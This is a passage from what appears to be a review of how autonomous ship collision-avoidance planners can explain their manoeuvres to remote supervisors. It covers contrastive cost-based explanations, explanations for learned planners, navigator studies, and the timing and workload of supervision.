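With the typical values $p=1$ and $q=4$, halving the distance makes the risk 16 times greater, while halving the time doubles it. The planner then multiplies the risk by a figure that rises with the square of the vessels' relative speed, because faster collisions do more damage. Johansen and colleagues warn that choosing these settings involves economic, ethical and legal questions as well as technical ones.

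### Finding the reason

To explain a choice, the software compares the chosen track, which Jose and colleagues call the "fact", with an alternative, $\tau'$, which they call the "foil". They use two foils for every encounter. One is the original route, with no avoiding action. The other is a different kind of manoeuvre, such as a port turn, a starboard turn, a reduction in speed, or a track closer to the original route. The software takes the lowest-scoring candidate of that kind, so it compares the chosen track with the best available port turn, for example. In their trial the researchers picked the kind of manoeuvre, though they note that other systems often leave this to the user.

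The software then finds every cost on which the chosen track does better than the alternative:

$$F_{\text{exp}}=\{f\in F \mid f(S,\tau^*)<f(S,\tau')\}$$

If the chosen track has a strictly lower total, there must be at least one such cost. The gap between the two totals is the sum of the gaps between the individual costs:

$$\phi(S,\tau^*)-\phi(S,\tau')=\sum_{f\in F}\left[f(S,\tau^*)-f(S,\tau')\right]$$

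The left-hand side is negative, so at least one term on the right must also be negative. The chosen track therefore does better on at least one cost. This argument fails when two tracks tie, because they may then have identical costs. In that case, the costs give no basis for choosing between them, so there is no preference to explain.

The chosen track often does better on several costs. To keep the explanation short, the software reports only the one with the largest saving:

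$$f_{\text{exp}}=\underset{f\in F_{\text{exp}}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\left[f(S,\tau^*)-f(S,\tau')\right]$$

The formula looks for a minimum because savings are negative numbers here.

### The cargo ship's turn in figures

Suppose the planner on the cargo ship can choose 40-degree turns, and 40 degrees is also the best port turn. The costs in this table are invented. The three costs it omits are zero for every track.

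| Cost | 40° to starboard (chosen) | Hold course | 40° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 6 | 90 | 0 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Departure from planned course | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Change from last course command | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **20** | **140** | **69** |

Compared with holding course, the starboard turn lowers the penalty for collision risk by 84 and the COLREGs penalty by 50. Because the collision risk penalty falls more, the system explains the turn with "CPA 1.3 nautical miles instead of 0.38".

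The starboard turn scores 50 better than the port turn on the COLREGs and 5 better on departure from the planned course. It scores slightly worse on collision risk, because the port turn would leave a wider gap of 2.2 miles between the ships. The COLREGs account for the largest difference, so the explanation is that the starboard turn complies with Rule 15, which covers crossings.

A supervisor needs both explanations, since the CPA alone would favour the port turn.

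### Putting costs into a navigator's terms

A saving of 84 means nothing to a ship's officer, so while the planner scores the tracks, the software also records a related quantity that navigators already use. It records the CPA for collision risk, the rule number for the COLREGs, and the change in course or speed for departures from the plan. It then inserts the relevant one into a ready-made sentence, shown on screen under the manoeuvre it concerns.

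The translation can go wrong, because the CPA is only part of the collision risk. Suppose the safe distance is one mile, and the planner is comparing two tracks that pass another vessel at the same relative speed. On one track, the vessels pass at 0.5 miles five minutes from now, which gives a risk of 3.2 by the formula above. On the other, they pass at 0.45 miles ten minutes from now, which gives about 2.4. The planner rates the later encounter as less risky, although it is closer. If this were the largest reduction, the explanation would present a CPA of 0.45 miles instead of 0.5 as an advantage. An officer would find that absurd, unless the sentence also gave the time to the CPA.

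In encounters with several vessels, Johansen and colleagues' formula bases the collision and COLREGs part of each track's score on the single vessel that presents the greatest hazard on that track. This may be a tanker for the chosen track and a ferry for the alternative. "CPA 0.9 miles instead of 0.4" would then compare distances to two different ships, so the explanation should name both.

The rule numbers that the system cites depend on how engineers coded the rules. Johansen and colleagues count an encounter as a crossing only if the two courses differ by more than 68.5 degrees, though they say another angle might suit some vessels better. After turning 40 degrees to port, the cargo ship would be heading north-west, only 50 degrees from the other vessel's westerly course. By that test, passing ahead of the other vessel would not breach Rule 15.

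The planner would still tend to avoid the port turn, because the original design assigns a higher cost to departing from the planned course to port than to starboard, in keeping with the COLREGs. But the cost avoided would then be counted under departure from the planned course. The ready-made sentence would describe a change of 40 degrees instead of 40 degrees, without giving the real reason, that ships should generally avoid turning to port here. For the explanations to make sense, engineers have to give each reason its own cost when designing the planner, even if the planner would steer the ship equally well with a combined cost.

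### What the chosen manoeuvre does worse

The explanation for rejecting the port turn leaves out the extra 0.9 miles it would have given, because the method considers only the costs on which the chosen track does better. The supervisor, who has to decide whether to reject the proposal, therefore reads only the argument in its favour.

The largest reduction in a penalty may also be too small to explain the choice. Suppose a manoeuvre lowers the penalty for collision risk by 30 and the penalty for breaking the COLREGs by 20, but raises the penalty for leaving the planned course by 40. The software would report the reduction for collision risk, which alone does not offset the increase of 40. The planner chose the manoeuvre only because the two reductions total 50.

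A fairly simple remedy is the "minimal sufficient explanation", which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues define in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* for software that learns by trial and error. The same arithmetic works for a sum of costs. The explanation reports the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, then the fewest disadvantages needed to show why each of those advantages mattered. In the example above, it would report both savings and the extra departure from course. For the cargo ship, the saving of 50 on the COLREGs easily outweighs the loss of 6 on collision risk, so the explanation could be "Complies with Rule 15, but passes 0.9 miles closer than a port turn". This is a few words longer, but it shows an officer the disadvantage of the manoeuvre.

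An experiment outside shipping suggests that explaining a plan's tradeoffs helps people judge it. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) gave 99 online participants a set of priorities and asked whether a delivery robot's route was the best one for those priorities. All the participants saw the route and its expected travel time, number of collisions and intrusiveness to people in the building. About half also read what another route would have improved and what it would have made worse. Their odds of judging correctly were 3.8 times higher than the other participants'.

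Sukkerd and colleagues estimate that without the explanation, a typical participant would recognise about 44% of the routes that did not suit their priorities, compared with 75% with it. But the participants had exact priorities, stated in dollars, and could use a calculator, whereas an officer has only a general sense of how long a detour is worth taking. The experiment also doesn't show that people would have done as well if they had read only about the gains.

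### Manoeuvres that the planner never tried

Jose and colleagues take every alternative from the planner's own list of candidates. This guarantees that no alternative has a lower total than the chosen track, but the manoeuvre an officer has in mind may not be on the list. In the smallest set that Johansen and colleagues recommend, the course change and engine setting stay the same throughout each simulated track. An officer who would rather hold course for four minutes and then turn 60 degrees could not compare that plan with the chosen track. Allowing one change of command along the way would increase the number of combinations from 52 to 2,704.

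Krarup and colleagues' software generates an alternative plan from the user's question. If someone asks why the original plan does not include a certain action, the software adds that action as a requirement, plans again and shows the two plans side by side. The user can then add further requirements. On a ship, an officer could draw a track on the chart, and the planner could simulate it and score it using the same seven costs.

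If the officer's track has the lowest total, no honest explanation could justify preferring the original proposal, and the software should propose the officer's track instead. If the officer's track has a higher total, the comparison shows why. An officer who learned that their track had a higher total mainly because of a heavy penalty for leaving the planned route could reasonably decide that the penalty was too heavy for this encounter. Krarup and colleagues accept that a user may finish such an exchange convinced that their own plan is better.

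### Vessels that the planner never detected

The planner calculates collision risk only for vessels that the sensors have detected. If the radar has missed the fishing boats near the cargo ship, they don't affect the choice of track. The system still explains its turn with "CPA 1.3 nautical miles instead of 0.38", which is correct for the crossing vessel, even though the ship is turning towards the boats.

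Listing the disadvantages of the turn would not help, because the planner's cost function doesn't include the boats there either. Replanning around the officer's question would not help either. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner take the same objects into account, which is not the case here.

Explanations can expose some other perception errors. If the software cites Rule 15 for a trawler with its nets out, an officer who can see the nets will know that the software has misclassified the vessel. However, the software cites no rule for a vessel it has missed, so the officer has no rule number to question.

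The supervisor may also get no explanation at all, because Jose and colleagues' software generates one only when the planner first departs from the planned course or speed. If the software misses the crossing vessel or mistakes it for an overtaking one, the planner holds course and the supervisor gets no message. The same method could also explain a decision to hold course, by comparing it with a starboard turn. A message such as "No turn needed: vessel to starboard is overtaking" would show the supervisor that the software had misclassified the vessel, but such messages wouldn't reveal a vessel that the software had missed.

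Supervisors need to see what the software has detected before they can rely on its explanations. Jose and colleagues put a table of the detected vessels on the same screen as the explanations. But the simulation supplied exact positions, so the officers who tried the screen never had to notice that a vessel was missing from the table.

The reasons also depend on predictions. To produce an explanation before the turn, the software simulates the encounter in five-second steps and runs the planner at each step until it proposes a manoeuvre. If the other vessel changes course in the meantime, the ship may do something else, and the explanation will be out of date.

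A more cautious planner would need fuller explanations. Johansen and colleagues also tested a version that allows for an error of one metre per second in another vessel's speed or three degrees in its direction. In one simulation with several crossing vessels, this made the ship stop and wait for them to pass. A supervisor who saw only the CPAs for straight-line tracks could easily think the stop unnecessary, so the explanation would have to include the possible error that led to it.

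### Planners that learn their behaviour

This method works because the planner has a list of costs that a person can read. Many newer planners have no such list. *Sim2Sea* (2026) describes rule-based planners as easy to interpret but weak in congested or changing traffic, which is one reason researchers have turned to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software practises in a simulator and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. The result is typically a neural network that turns data about the surrounding traffic directly into a steering command. Its performance depends partly on which situations its training covered, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026). Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) warn in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that such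 networks are hard for remote operators and nearby seafarers to understand or predict.

Engineers can check a network's behaviour without knowing what caused it. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) turns three give-way rules into a logical formula with time limits. If an encounter persists, the ship must make the right manoeuvre within a set time and remove the risk of collision within twice that time. Engineers can use the formula to show that a turn broke the rules, but a supervisor would still not know what the network was responding to.

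One way to recover the reasons is to build a readable sum into the training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this reward decomposition, because it divides the reward into parts that a person can understand. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, applied a similar idea to a simulated ship that had to reach a waypoint while avoiding up to six others. Their system has two networks. The actor chooses the rudder angle, and the critic estimates how much future reward that angle will bring. They divided the critic's estimate into one part for reaching the waypoint and one for each other ship:

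$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{wp}}(s_{\text{wp}},a)+\sum_i Q_{\text{ca}}(s_i,a)$$

Here $a$ is the rudder angle, $s_{\text{wp}}$ the ship's position relative to the waypoint, and $s_i$ the data on ship $i$. They then compared each part with its value if the ship had kept the rudder straight, much as Jose and colleagues compare a manoeuvre with the original route. In one encounter, the ship turned right after 600 seconds and the collision-avoidance part improved. At 750 seconds it turned left, and the waypoint part improved while the collision-avoidance part got worse. A supervisor could read the right turn as avoiding traffic and the left turn as going back towards the waypoint.

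This explanation is less certain than one from a planner that chooses the ship's track by adding up costs, because the actor chooses the rudder angle and the critic only guided its training. Yoshioka and Hashimoto say that their interpretation may not match the network's actual intention. They also tried a measure that combines the danger from each ship with its attention weight, which is how much that ship counts in the actor's calculation. The two measures agreed at around 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds, and the researchers want experts to help evaluate them. The reward has no separate term for the COLREGs, so neither measure could explain a turn in terms of a specific rule.

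Dividing up the reward can mislead if the parts don't reflect what the whole system will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues found this with an existing method that trains each part separately. In a simple grid world, their software stopped next to some treasure and repeatedly tried to move into a wall. The part responsible for gold predicted that the software would collect gold later, but it never did. Yoshioka and Hashimoto avoid this fault by training the parts together.

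Another approach is to explain a simpler copy of the network. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) note in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* that general-purpose tools for explaining neural networks can be too slow to use while a ship is moving, so they used a decision tree instead. The tree groups situations by features such as the vessel's distance from its berth, and has a weighted sum of the inputs for each group. It runs alongside the network, and its weights show how much each input contributed to the command.

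In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) improved the linear model tree that approximates the docking network and adapted its output for seafarers. The network used nine inputs to control a simulated vessel's three thrusters. Nine sets of weights would be too much to read while docking, so the researchers combined them into four groups: distance to the berth, speed, heading and the nearest obstacle. An operator might see that the obstacle contributed most to the latest command, but not what the command was meant to achieve or why the network chose it over another manoeuvre.

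The best tree had 312 groups, and its commands differed from the network's by an average of about 1% to 2% of their range. Individual errors could be larger, and in groups where the tree always gives the same command, it cannot explain that command. Gjærum and colleagues point out that the explanations would be guaranteed to be correct only if the tree replaced the network and steered the vessel itself. When they tested this in the simulator, the trees docked the vessel less well than the network did.

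## Do explanations of objectives help supervisors judge a manoeuvre?

Officers who have tried explanations of a manoeuvre mostly say they find them useful. The maritime studies have mainly collected opinions and have not scored officers' decisions, so it is still unclear whether explanations help officers approve good manoeuvres and reject bad ones.

### What navigators ask for when they get only a route

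*Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes how 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them students, used a decision aid called AIM, which the marine technology company Wärtsilä had developed but not yet put on sale. AIM draws a suggested change of course or speed on the electronic chart. It can also show how the encounter would develop if the other ships held their course and speed. The navigators sailed simulated three-ship encounters of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without, with participants on separate bridges.

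Most participants said they would like to use AIM on a real ship, and thought that playing the encounter forward contributed most to safety. But the phrase "black box" came up several times in the interviews, and they wanted to know how and why AIM had arrived at a suggestion. They also recognised that more information could overload them.

The officers' opinion of a suggestion depended heavily on whether it matched their own plan. When it did, they compared AIM to a buddy or a co-pilot. When it differed early in an encounter, they criticised it strongly and soon disregarded it. If AIM's early suggestions had matched their plan, they seemed more tolerant of later differences. Judging suggestions this way is poor supervision, and a stated reason would give officers something to check besides their own plan.

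AIM's suggestions depended partly on its settings, as Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) explain in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, a longer report on the same trial. The researchers had set a CPA of half a nautical mile and a time to CPA of 20 to 24 minutes. A higher time setting makes suggestions appear earlier, so a navigator who wondered why AIM suggested turning so soon may have been seeing the effect of a value the researchers had chosen.

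Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, deliberately gave navigators very little information. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, acted as supervisors ashore, responsible for eight ships. When a ship's plan needed checking, the student went to its simulated bridge, with as little as 60 seconds left before a manoeuvre was necessary. The chart showed the suggested route as a dotted red line, without reasons, and the autopilot would follow it unless the student intervened. An experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance. Four of the eight routes could have been better, but none led to a collision.

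On scales from 0 to 100%, the students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87% on average, but the ease of understanding it at only 59%. In interviews, they said they could often work out the reasons from the traffic and the COLREGs. Five of the seven found this much harder when the route took account of more than one ship.

One route confused several of the seven students. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and the route line seemed to turn to port and pass ahead of both. It actually passed behind one ship, then turned to port to give the other more room. A function that played the encounter forward would have cleared this up without any statement of the software's objectives, and all seven students asked for one. Four wanted to know which COLREGs the software had applied and why this was the correct manoeuvre. Three wanted the software to mark the ships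 it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority.

These requests, and the Swedish navigators' liking for AIM's preview, suggest that navigators want to see what will happen at least as much as they want to know why. Madsen and colleagues later included simulations in their transparency layers.

The students' ratings are also a reason to be careful with self-reported understanding. Five of the seven gave the system's accuracy a score within eight points of their score for how easily they understood its reasoning. The student who found the reasoning hardest to follow (21%) also rated the system least accurate (20%), although everyone had received the same share of good and poor routes. Seven people are too few to prove much, but navigators may well report not understanding a route because they disagree with it, or assume they understand it because they agree.

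### Four officers, four encounters

Jose and colleagues gave officers the reasons that these navigators had lacked. The four participants held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates, which cover captains and chief mates. Each officer watched videos of four encounters, two with one other vessel and two with a pair of vessels. The screen showed the proposed track, the original route, one alternative and short statements of what the proposal did better. The officer then wrote down whether to accept or decline the proposal.

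| Trial | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 | Officer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | Decline | Decline | Decline | Accept |
| 4 | Accept | Decline | Accept | Accept |

Afterwards, the officers rated the explanations from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning uncertain or neutral. The ratings were generally favourable for usefulness in supervision, understanding the system's reasoning, having an alternative to compare, and overall preference.

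The officers were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for them to accept or decline a manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues think the screen may be part of the reason, because it lacked the plotting tools and live camera pictures that a navigator would expect. An officer who would normally check a turn on radar first can hardly be confident about it after reading one sentence.

There were also doubts about whether explanations help officers react quickly. Jose and colleagues took the answers to a question about this as a sign of extra workload, though they measured neither workload nor reaction time. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the track was clear enough by itself, but another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

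*Less or More* (2025), a study outside shipping, tested explanations on very small devices and found that people took longer to select an AI recommendation when it came with an explanation. Structured explanations delayed them less than unstructured ones. But the explanations also improved people's understanding of the recommendation.

Three of the four officers would have preferred to choose the alternative themselves. One considered slowing down an unnecessary alternative because ships rarely reduce speed to avoid each other. Learning why the software rejected slowing down is of little use to an officer who would never have considered it.

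Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, may have seen the same problem with an imaginary pancake-making robot. In one scenario, people preferred a full explanation to a contrastive one. The contrastive explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that most people had not been thinking of tossing it.

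### Why three officers declined the third manoeuvre

In the third trial, two vessels were approaching head-on. Three officers declined the proposal because they wanted to communicate with the other vessels and choose a different manoeuvre that would breach a COLREGs rule. The fourth accepted it and apparently found that seeing the alternative made this easier.

The three who declined wanted to call the other ships and agree on who would go where, which the planner can't do because it only chooses among tracks for its own ship. They did not complain that the proposal was unclear. An officer could understand that the software chose its track because the alternative broke a rule, and still prefer the alternative once the other ships had agreed to it.

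Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of understanding, because an officer may follow the reasoning completely and still decline a manoeuvre, or may accept one just because the track looks good. The trial didn't test how well any of the four understood the planner.

It is also unclear who was right. Agreeing on an exception by radio takes time, and it can go badly wrong if the wrong ship answers or two officers misunderstand each other, but it may be sensible on a route where the crews know one another. Jose and colleagues did not assess performance, so they had no basis for saying whether the three refusals showed good or bad judgement.

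The explanation could still have been useful to an officer who meant to overrule the software. If it shows that the software chose its track to comply with a rule, the officer knows that overruling it would mean giving up that compliance. If the reason given is instead a small CPA to one of the vessels, breaking the rule may not solve the problem.

### What limits the four-officer study

Four officers are enough for an exploratory study, which aims to show whether a screen is confusing or an idea is worth pursuing, but too few to show how officers in general would respond. Jose and colleagues also had no comparison group that judged the same encounters without explanations, and the screen always showed the proposed track and the detected vessels as well. The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals, but they might have made the same decisions without the explanations.

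The officers could pause and rewind the videos. Jose and colleagues reminded them that the situations were time-critical, but a reminder creates much less pressure than an approaching ship. The results are therefore better evidence of what officers think of explanations they have time to read than of how they would use them on watch.

The simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable eight-metre boat with a top speed of about 34 knots, so a supervisor who approves a poor turn has a good chance of correcting it. A loaded cargo ship responds slowly, which makes the same mistake harder to undo. One officer thought comparing tracks might be especially valuable on large ships for this reason, but the study didn't include any.

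Conditions were also unusually easy, with a calm sea, nothing to run aground on and perfect information about where the other vessels were.

Finally, the officers may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty, and Jose and colleagues warn that this effect usually fades. The researchers had introduced the officers to contrastive explanations before the trials and then asked how useful they were, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

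### A survey of 66 seafarers

Jirak and colleagues reached more people with a simpler task in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. Of the 166 people who opened their online survey, 66 completed it. Respondents imagined being a ship's master whose officer of the watch had called them to the bridge too late. They described what they would do based on still images of the traffic, then saw the images again with the output of a "maritime assistant". There was no working assistant, and the researchers had prepared its output to match the correct decision.

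One scenario was a routine encounter with a clear solution. The other was more ambiguous, with four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

The explanations in the survey were importance scores for speed and rudder. Respondents could see which of the two had counted for more in the assistant's decision, but not whether the manoeuvre was meant to increase the passing distance or comply with a rule. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about explanations of objectives.

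Respondents generally found the output easy to understand. They tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements, such as that they could trust it. Their trust did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. This result is hard to interpret as good or bad, because the assistant was right in both scenarios and gave them no reason to trust it less.

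Jirak and colleagues asked respondents whether seeing the assistant had changed what they intended to do. The median answer was 2 out of 5, or "somewhat disagree". Most respondents had already interpreted the situation correctly and meant to do what the assistant recommended, so they had no reason to change their plans. The low score therefore does not show that the explanations had no influence.

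Agreement with this statement was slightly higher in the busier scenario. Jirak and colleagues suggest that seafarers may be more inclined to consult an assistant when traffic is ambiguous. This is plausible but needs a better test, in which the most informative respondents would be those who began with the wrong answer.

Using statistical analysis, the researchers found that the eight questions about the assistant's output measured three separate underlying factors. An officer may find an explanation clear but of little use, or useful but distracting, and an average score would hide this.

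### Useful, understood and correct

The maritime evidence is strongest on whether navigators find explanations useful. Navigators ask for reasons when they don't get them, and the four officers who received reasons mostly liked them, although people can like an explanation without learning anything from it.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people in the United States chose the best ages for imaginary couples and individuals to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. During practice, a third received useful explanations of the right answers, a third received empty explanations with no new information, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without help. Those who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations.

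An empty explanation, such as "This is the safest available manoeuvre", sounds reassuring but gives the supervisor nothing to check. Favourable ratings from officers can't establish that stating the closest point of approach (CPA), as in "CPA 1.3 nautical miles instead of 0.38", helps supervisors judge the manoeuvre any better.

Ratings can also make an explanation look worse than it is. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the software to reach another result. They improved task performance, although people found explanations in the form of rules simpler and more satisfying. In one earlier experiment cited in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction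 and trust without significantly improving people's predictions of what the software would do. In another, they improved predictions but did not reliably make people more confident.

The maritime studies offer little evidence of comprehension beyond the navigators' own reports. The experiment in *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) shows one way to measure comprehension separately from acceptance and self-rated understanding. The researchers removed the explanation, asked participants whether they would accept the recommendation, and then tested what they had understood. One test question was about a single fact, and another required participants to combine at least two pieces of information. Participants also rated their own understanding.

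For the cargo ship in the crossing encounter, the factual question could be which rule favoured the starboard turn. A harder question would be what the software would do if the other vessel approached from port. A supervisor who understood the role of the crossing rule would expect the ship to hold its course at first.

The maritime studies have not shown that explanations lead to more correct decisions. Jose and colleagues say this part of their question needs further work. The delivery-robot experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, but it did not involve ships.

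Winikoff's experiment shows why it matters to include a group that receives no explanation. In the experiment, 104 people in three groups read about the pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones, and on its own this result would have made contrastive explanations look like a clear success. But neither group's trust differed significantly from that of the third group, which received no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none.

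A maritime trial could give some officers the explanations and others only the track, and include manoeuvres that they ought to reject. If officers who saw only the track rejected half of the bad manoeuvres, and explanations raised this to 70%, the trial would need about 90 independent judgements of bad manoeuvres in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Jose and colleagues collected only 16 judgements, from four officers, and none was of a manoeuvre that the researchers had designed to be wrong.

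## When should each kind of information be given, and when does it do harm?

During an encounter, the supervisor needs to see what the software has detected, what it is about to do and whether it is waiting for approval. These facts change from minute to minute, so a briefing can't cover them. But the software can give its reasons for a manoeuvre before the turn, when the supervisor asks, or in a review after the watch. Timing matters because the ships keep getting closer while the supervisor reads, and extra information can make decisions worse.

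### How long the supervisor has

Suppose two ships meet head-on at 15 knots each, so they close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. If the software detects the other ship at six miles and the supervisor wants their own ship to act by the time the two are three miles apart, the supervisor has six minutes to notice the alert, understand the encounter and decide what to do. If a headland hides the other ship until it is four miles away, the supervisor has only two minutes.

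In the crossing encounter, the closest approach is 16 minutes away. The proposed 40-degree turn would leave 1.3 miles between the vessels if made at once, but each minute of delay reduces that gap by about a tenth of a mile. After five minutes, the same turn would leave 0.8 miles, and the ship would have to turn about 60 degrees to get back to 1.3. A countdown to the closest approach would therefore make the supervisor feel less hurried than they should. A better countdown would end when the proposed turn no longer leaves an acceptable gap, which is less than three minutes away if the minimum is one mile.

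Navigators may also differ in how long they need to take over control. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) investigates whether this time depends on experience at sea, traffic, weather and fatigue. If it does, a warning early enough for a rested captain in clear weather may come too late for a tired officer in heavy traffic.

### One person watching several ships

Zhang and colleagues describe a "six-ships concept", in which one operator supervises up to six vessels in open sea with little traffic and spends about ten minutes an hour on each. Each ship therefore goes unwatched for 50 minutes at a time. If six-minute decisions like the one in the head-on meeting came up at random moments, about 73% of them would start and finish while the supervisor was looking at other ships.

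The arrangement therefore depends on alerts, which don't help with a vessel the software has missed. Alerts also work best when encounters come one at a time. If each of the six ships had one six-minute encounter an hour, there would be about a 41% chance that another encounter was already under way when one began. With three ships, the chance would be 19%. A supervisor handling two encounters at once would have about three minutes for each, minus the time spent switching between them. Passing one of the ships to a second shore crew, as the Norwegian partners intend, would relieve the first supervisor, but the new crew would start with no knowledge of the encounter.

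Nobody has established how many ships one person can safely watch. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis, notes that little experimental research exists on the question. In its own experiment, 13 people monitored one, three or six vessels. Zhang and colleagues doubt that one person can monitor a large number, because current displays barely support effective monitoring of even one uncrewed vessel.

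The best experiment so far gave supervisors much less than six minutes to act. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) recruited 32 navigators and video game players to supervise one or three simulated vessels. After 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring, each participant had to deal with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect it and take over. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds to act, and some had a decision support system.

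Participants performed worse when they had three vessels to monitor, when they had less time, and when they had no decision support. How long they monitored affected their boredom but had only a minor effect on performance, though 30 minutes is far shorter than a normal watch. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

This is good evidence that time and the number of ships matter. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because Veitch and colleagues compared having decision support with having none, not systems that explained more with systems that explained less. Designers would most like to know whether support helps most when time is shortest, but the experiment could hardly show this with only 32 participants, because its five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations.

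### Constant display or display on request

A constant display lets the supervisor see a problem without first suspecting one. If the circle around a fishing boat disappears because the radar has lost the boat, a supervisor who is looking at the chart may notice. If the circle were shown only in a menu, the supervisor would have no reason to open it at that moment.

Showing more information fills the screen, and the navigators in van de Merwe's experiment took longer to understand the plan on a fuller screen. The National Academies cite a 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues in which showing a system's uncertainty helped people take over from it but increased their workload. The extra workload may be justified for someone supervising one ship but not for someone supervising six.

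Showing information only on request spares supervisors from reading what they don't need. An officer who finds a turn to starboard obvious can approve it straight away, while one who is puzzled by a turn to port can ask for the reason. But people ask when something looks wrong, and a plan can look sensible even when the automation has missed a vessel. Showing information on request therefore works better for reasons than for the list of detected vessels.

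In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people benefit from choosing how much to see. Greater transparency made participants more accurate in deciding when to rely on the automation, but letting them choose the level was no better than a fixed setting. Officers might still like having the choice, but designers would need to find a good default either way.

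Zhang and colleagues propose that software should choose which kind of information to give the supervisor. The system would estimate the supervisor's state from signs such as slow responses, workload and recent interventions, and combine that estimate with the traffic, the visibility, the quality of the data link and its own uncertainty. It would then choose among an overview, a reason, a statement of uncertainty, a set of alternatives and an explanation meant for an emergency takeover.

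A display that adapts to an estimate of the supervisor's workload could help when that workload changes suddenly, but the estimate will sometimes be wrong. A supervisor who responds slowly may be overloaded and need less information, or may be checking the plan carefully and want more. A changing display is also one more piece of automation to understand. If no uncertainty warning appears, the supervisor has to work out whether uncertainty is low or the software has withheld the warning because it rated their workload as too high. A safer version would let the software shorten or postpone explanations but never hide detected vessels, sensor faults or the control mode.

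### Explaining a turn before it begins

In the head-on meeting, an explanation that appeared only at three miles would come too late to inform the supervisor's decision. If the software simulated the encounter in advance, as Jose and colleagues' software does, it could give the explanation at six miles, and the supervisor would have the full six minutes to consider it.

If the other ship then alters course at five miles, the reason for the turn may no longer hold. The software should mark what has changed rather than just replace the sentence on the screen, because someone who has already read that sentence has little cause to read it again. If the supervisor has already approved the turn, the software should ask for approval again.

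Explanations can also be given too early. Many vessels on a collision course at 12 miles will turn for unrelated reasons before they come near. A supervisor who gets an explanation for each one will soon learn to ignore explanations.

### Moving explanations out of the watch

Some researchers would not give people most of this information at the moment of decision. The National Academies attribute this position to Miller, who had military operations in mind. The argument is that people in demanding operations will be too overloaded to review and evaluate what an AI system is doing, so they have to learn how it works beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings.

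The argument against giving explanations when people are very busy is strongest for long ones. The National Academies agree that people generally can't absorb these at such times, and mention researchers who call the worst examples "soliloquies", in which a system recites its entire chain of reasoning.

Endsley replies that systems which learn will change after the briefing, so only a real-time display can show supervisors what the software is about to do. The National Academies add that companies can update even conventional software remotely, with little notice to the people who operate it.

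How much this matters at sea depends on the software. If a planner's penalties change only when the company installs an update, the company can brief its supervisors each time. A useful briefing would describe how the ship's behaviour has changed, for example that it now keeps 0.8 miles from fishing vessels instead of 0.5, rather than list the new settings. If a neural network kept learning in service, a briefing could be out of date within a week.

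Miller and Endsley are also partly talking about different information. Nobody can tell a supervisor in the morning which boats the radar will miss that afternoon, and a supervisor in the middle of a turn doesn't need an explanation of the planner's seven penalties. Miller and Endsley disagree more directly about when to give the reason for a particular manoeuvre. The National Academies want research to settle such questions for each class of operation and degree of time pressure. Until then, a one-sentence reason seems worth showing live if the supervisor has several minutes, and worth saving for later if they have 20 seconds.

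Merchant ships also have long quiet periods, so a debriefing can take place during the watch. When no other ships are nearby, a supervisor could replay the morning's encounters and try to predict each turn. This would take some attention away from the present, but it may be a better use of the time than watching a screen on which nothing is happening.

### When an extra line makes decisions worse

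Information can do harm even when people have time to read it. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied complacency, the tendency to go along with automation without checking it. They ran two experiments for the US Army, each with 60 people, mostly young adults from a university and the surrounding area.

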